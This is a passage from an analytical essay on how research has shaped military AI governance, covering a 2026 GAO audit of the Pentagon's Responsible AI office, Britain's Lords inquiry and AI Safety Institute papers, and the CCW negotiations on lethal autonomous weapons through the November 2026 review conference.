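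The claim that delay is the greater danger therefore can't be right for every weapon. It is most convincing for a defence against drones that are already killing soldiers, provided the defence is unlikely to hit friendly aircraft. It is least convincing for a weapon that could start a war between nuclear powers, because H could be in the millions. The strategy's sentence gives no figure for either risk, partly because few of the studies produced an estimate of p that an official could have used.

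The administration still supports some testing. Its June memorandum requires systems to be reliable and controllable, and gave the department and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods to the White House. It also calls for an AI test range and for training on the limits of AI systems. These measures would meet several of the panels' earlier requests, but it is unclear whether the department has enough people to carry them out.

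### The October 2026 audit

GAO published its audit of Responsible AI on 14 October 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office running the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. The Pentagon had 378 recorded uses of AI that month. The armed services and defence agencies do most of the detailed work, but the office is supposed to guide them, and three people can't give much guidance on 378 projects.

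Coordination had also lapsed. The Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the department were meant to solve common problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials blamed the gap on other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told auditors that they had faced problems during this period that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out how others had organised their oversight. After meetings resumed, the council still had no charter setting out responsibilities.

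The gap began before the Trump administration took office, so the January 2026 strategy did not cause it. The empty posts do not show that the department disregarded the principles, since AI specialists are expensive and hard to recruit. But the audit weakens any claim that written principles reliably changed how projects worked.

Auditors also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Respondents for four of the projects reported no requirements that matched the Responsible AI priorities, and those for three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected cases can't give a reliable rate for all 378, but they show that a principle adopted in 2020 had not reached some projects six years later.

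GAO recommended that the AI office define the council's duties and deal with its staffing problem, and the department agreed to both. The department has carried out some of GAO's earlier recommendations on the subject, but not all. After one audit, the AI office issued guidance in March 2024 with a process for deciding each year whether to revise its strategy, and GAO concluded that this met its recommendation. This case is unusually well documented because GAO had asked for a specific change and then checked whether it happened. GAO also recommended that the department fully define and identify its AI workforce. Officials promised in August 2024 to do so, but GAO still lists that recommendation as open.

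The department argued in its 2022 plan that responsible AI would speed adoption, because people hesitate to use systems they don't trust and evidence of safety would build that trust. If so, leaving seven of ten posts empty hinders both adoption and safety. The argument is plausible for commanders who have seen a system fail, but research on automation bias suggests that other users may trust a machine too readily.

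### Britain's inquiry into AI in weapons

In Britain, a House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 examining AI in weapon systems and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that December. The Ministry of Defence had promised in 2022 that its use of AI would be "ambitious, safe and responsible", and the committee found that the ministry had not yet put this into practice. Among other things, the committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout a weapon's life, and seek an international ban on AI in nuclear command and control.

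In its February 2024 reply, the government repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It declined to adopt an official definition, arguing that one would have little practical use and could hinder international talks. The committee had the better case, because nobody can check a promise not to build a type of weapon if the government won't say which weapons it includes. Officials also need a definition to know which systems require special review, and Britain could not produce anything like the Pentagon's yearly report to Congress without deciding what to count.

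The government promised to maintain human political control of nuclear weapons at all times. This falls short of what the committee wanted, because it would still allow AI to help produce the warning a prime minister acts on. RAND's researchers thought disaster was more likely to come from a false warning than from a machine launching missiles by itself.

The ministry published detailed rules on dependable AI in November 2024. They require project teams to identify risks and name people responsible for managing them, which matches much of the committee's advice. But the ministry was preparing the rules while the committee was still at work, so it is hard to tell what the inquiry changed. The documented result is a public reply in which the government had to state and defend its position, something American panels that advise the Pentagon seldom receive.

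### The papers before Britain's AI institute

On 26 October 2023, a week before the AI Safety Summit, the British government published papers on the risks of advanced AI. One described what the most capable models could do and the harm they might cause. The Government Office for Science wrote another, with scenarios for 2030. A third drew on intelligence assessments to forecast that, up to 2025, generative AI would amplify existing threats more than it created new ones. In a speech that day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak discussed the papers and announced the AI Safety Institute.

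The government made the main decision before the papers came out, so this is a weaker case of studies leading to a new institution and budget than the timing suggests. In April 2023 it promised an initial £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, and the institute grew out of that taskforce. The papers helped Sunak explain the institute to the public. They may also have affected what it tests, since both the papers and its early work covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The speech and the dates don't establish that Britain would have chosen differently without the papers.

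The Office for Science wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from highly capable AI that people failed to control. A year later, RAND's team told the US government that there was "no compelling evidence" AI could take control from people within 30 years. Both statements fit the same thin evidence, but the British wording gives officials more reason to fund research than the American wording, which makes it easier to wait.

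## How the results have been used in international talks

A government can restrain only its own forces, but a flash war involves two sides. States have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons since 2014, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Drafts there have drawn on research, but by the end of 2026 the states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty.

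### How the Geneva process works

The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty. States add protocols to it, each with rules for one type of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. The usual example of success is the 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before armies used them. That protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The convention has 128 parties, and they have added no protocol since 2003.

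The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any of them objects. This keeps the major military powers in the talks, since none of them can be outvoted. It also lets a single country that wants no rules block every proposal.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. The parties then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), made up of national delegations, usually of diplomats, military officers and lawyers. Researchers, campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) can attend most sessions and speak, but they can't approve or block a text.

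In 2023 the parties asked the group to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary document, so delegates could draft possible rules without first deciding whether they would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put the elements into a "rolling text" and revised it as delegations objected. In September 2026 he said the work had taken 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

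### How research reaches the delegates

Researchers need a government or the chair to put their ideas into the negotiating text. UNIDIR has briefed delegates since the early meetings, and SIPRI has presented its surveys of existing weapons. These briefings gave small delegations technical knowledge that they could not easily have afforded.

Germany's foreign ministry funded the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), which was intended specifically for these talks. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs, a research institute in Berlin, set up the panel in 2017. It brought together specialists in robotics, law, ethics and military affairs from several countries. The panel advised delegates to spend less time defining the weapons and more time on what people must be able to do. It believed that operators needed to understand the situation and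 be able to intervene, and that designers had to make both possible before a weapon reached the battlefield. It also thought that no single standard of control would suit every weapon and setting.

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout a weapon's life. That fits iPRAW's advice well, but it also fits American policy, which has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012. iPRAW may have helped delegates accept a compromise they would have reached anyway.

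Working papers are easier to trace because states submit them in their own names. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists an Australian paper about the expert meetings Australia had held on legal reviews of autonomous weapons. It also lists a paper on bias from Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama. The December 2025 draft asked states to review whether each weapon could be used legally and to prevent unintended bias, including in data sets.

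The draft also called for understandable controls, clear instructions and training to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements". That term is central to Directive 3000.09, so lessons from the Patriot shootdowns probably reached the UN draft through that policy, although the draft cites neither the directive nor the shootdowns.

### From a study to the draft text

In June 2020 SIPRI and the ICRC, which both get much of their funding from governments, published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The study examined what human control could mean once a weapon was operating by itself. Part of the answer was to restrict in advance what the weapon could attack, for how long and over what area.

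A simple model shows why this helps. Suppose a drone that hunts for tanks sometimes mistakes a civilian vehicle for one:

expected mistakes = vehicles met per km² per hour × area × hours × chance of a mistake per vehicle

In an example with invented numbers, a drone meets two vehicles per km² per hour and misidentifies 0.1% of them. It would make two mistakes on average if it searched 100 km² for ten hours, but 0.02 if it searched 10 km² for one hour. The limits on area and time reduce the expected mistakes a hundredfold whatever the error rate is, as long as it stays the same, which is a big advantage because almost nobody in the field knows the error rate.

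In 2021 the ICRC's formal position on autonomous weapons recommended that states limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. The expert group's 2023 report also called for these limits. The December 2025 draft asked states to restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". The text the group adopted in September 2026 kept limits on targets, time, area and scale.

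The ICRC is the best-documented link, because it co-wrote the study and then took part in the talks. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reports that delegates discussed wording the ICRC had drafted. Another source was US Directive 3000.09, whose 2012 version already required weapons to complete their attacks within a time consistent with the commander's intentions. The 2023 version added a geographic area. The limits may have survived when other safeguards didn't because the United States had already accepted similar ones for its own weapons.

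### What the text lost in September

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. In it, the group asks states to ensure that weapons can be deactivated where feasible, and to guard against automation bias and bias in data and AI models. The delegations also agreed for the first time on what a lethal autonomous weapon system is. Their description excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time.

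The final text left out several safeguards from the December draft. The draft prohibited using a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC said that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was not in the final text. The draft also asked states to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission settings, including by learning during an operation. In the United Nations transcript, the French delegate lists this among the missing elements, along with legal reviews of modified systems and technical details of testing.

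The talks covered most of the findings about operators but left out several about software. The omitted findings concern problems with learning systems that JASON and the Defense Science Board had described years earlier.

According to a Washington Post story summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats removed many safeguards on the last day, including a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected. A fuller summary from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), adds that the two countries removed wording on predictable and reliable operation. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

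The Post's account relied on documents and three unnamed people, but Austria publicly confirmed part of it. Its delegate said a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, to a text that had taken three years. The American delegate called the result a "collective success" and said the group had simply needed more time on some subjects, including modified weapons.

### The November 2026 review conference

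The parties hold a review conference every five years. The seventh, presided over by Ambassador Julien Thöni of Switzerland, had to decide what the experts would do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version of this plan (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

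| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven-country group | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

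Most states at the conference appear to have wanted binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but according to Jurist, the count includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument. Even if the count is generous, opponents were clearly a minority.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, marking wording still in dispute. On Friday a "framework protocol" was proposed, then reduced to an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the mandate on screen was to "negotiate, by consensus,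 an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. the mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The experts must also recommend whether the parties should adopt that instrument as a binding protocol. They will meet for ten days in 2027 and ten in 2028, and report to the parties' meeting that year. They will have 20 days to write the complete instrument, after needing 30 for its elements. The United States had said in September that the next stage would need more sessions.

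Switzerland called the decision a "significant step forward", and it goes further than the 2023 mandate because the experts now have to write an instrument rather than parts of one. But the report also needs consensus, so any state can block a recommendation for binding rules in 2028, as Russia blocked a word in 2026.

### The arguments over binding rules

Supporters argue that the laws of war assume a person who makes decisions and can answer for them. According to bdnews24 (2026), In den Bosch described their concern as an accountability gap, since the law places duties on states and people but not on machines. Austria added that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. The ICRC wanted a treaty to go further than the elements. In its working paper, the ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to attack only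 objects that are military by nature.

The United States argued that states could revise a voluntary document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It said that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia said that existing law fully applied and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. India warned against rules that would stigmatise new technology. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the September text but said it should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

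The American argument about speed has some force, given how quickly advances in AI have made official reports out of date. But a treaty doesn't have to specify a weapon's software to require that people be able to stop the weapon, and a voluntary document can also take years. The United States' plan would have produced a first version only at the end of 2029, at least a year after the draft protocols its opponents wanted.

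A better argument against a quick treaty is that the states with the most advanced weapons might not join it. 日本時事新聞 points out that Japan could then be bound while its neighbours were not. South Africa wanted binding rules but also warned against moving the talks elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines had done so in 1997, when they negotiated a treaty outside the CCW. Most countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and China never did. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify.

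### Evidence or interests?

Disagreement about the evidence partly explains the result. Since few studies gave failure rates, a delegate could accept every finding and still doubt that a new law would save lives. The United States also suggested that states exchange information on how they apply existing law, which could improve the evidence.

National interests explain more of the dispute than disagreement about risk does. In the last hours of the conference, delegates argued over the word "negotiate". If they had mainly disagreed about risk, they would have argued over failure rates or asked for a joint study. According to Xinhua's summary, several of the safeguards deleted in September resembled rules in Directive 3000.09, so Washington had accepted similar ones for its own forces while opposing them in an international text. The Pentagon was rewriting the directive at the time, and a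 UN commitment could have restricted the changes.

The United States also changed its votes, supporting UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but opposing them in 2025 and 2026. The obvious change was the new administration, which wanted to adopt military AI faster and was more sceptical of international rules. No major study in that period found the weapons to be safer.

An advanced arms industry doesn't determine a country's position, however, since France makes sophisticated weapons and was willing to negotiate. The East Asia Institute, a South Korean think tank, attributed the September deletions to American scepticism about international oversight combined with Russian distrust of Western-led rules, according to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款，“修改速度之快令规模较小的代表团应接不暇* (2026). This plausibly explains why two rivals wanted the same changes. Better accident data probably wouldn't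 have persuaded either government in November, though it could make refusal more embarrassing, as casualty figures did in the campaign against mines.

### Declarations, summits and UN votes

States that want to act sooner have several voluntary options. These do not require consensus among all 128 CCW parties, but they do not create binding limits on weapons.

| Text | Risks it covers | Support |
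|---|---|---|
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Automation bias, unintended bias, poor testing, unintended behaviour | 58 states by late 2024, including Britain but not China or Russia |
| Hague summit, 2023 | Harm from adopting AI before testing it enough | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Design flaws, bias, miscalculation, arms races, escalation | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
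| A Coruña summit, 2026 | Weak testing, unclear responsibility, poor training | 35 states, without the United States or China |
| UN General Assembly committee, October 2026 | Arms races, a lower threshold for war, spread to non-state groups | 163 votes for, 5 against, 9 abstentions |

The declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy is the most specific about how engineers and commanders should work. Under it, states should define each system's uses, test it throughout its life, train people to recognise its limits and be able to switch it off. These measures are similar to the Pentagon's 2020 principles. The first version also included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed in November 2023 left this out. The declaration has no inspections or required reports, so a state's endorsement is weak evidence of what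 its military does.

The Netherlands held the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague. The summit's text acknowledged that a country could suffer by adopting AI too late as well as too early, which helps explain its wide support. The document from the later Seoul summit covered nuclear control and more of the strategic risks that RAND and UNIDIR had identified. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the result, and the summits had lost the support of the states whose restraint would matter most.

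General Assembly resolutions reach the most countries, because a majority is enough to pass them. They can also cover subjects missing from the CCW drafts negotiated in Geneva. Those drafts deal mainly with whether an attack is lawful and don't cover escalation between two automated forces, which can happen even if each attack is lawful. The first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, expressed concern about arms races and a lower threshold for conflict. A 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York, where Robert in den Bosch gave a briefing on the Geneva talks (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

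In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW parties to "advance to negotiations". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The vote took place three weeks before the review conference and showed how few states were opposed, but it could not override their veto there.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, according to his office. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Shared incident reports would be especially valuable, but it is unclear from the outline whether they would cover military incidents. The G20 works by consensus,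 so any member, including the United States or Russia, could block the compact.
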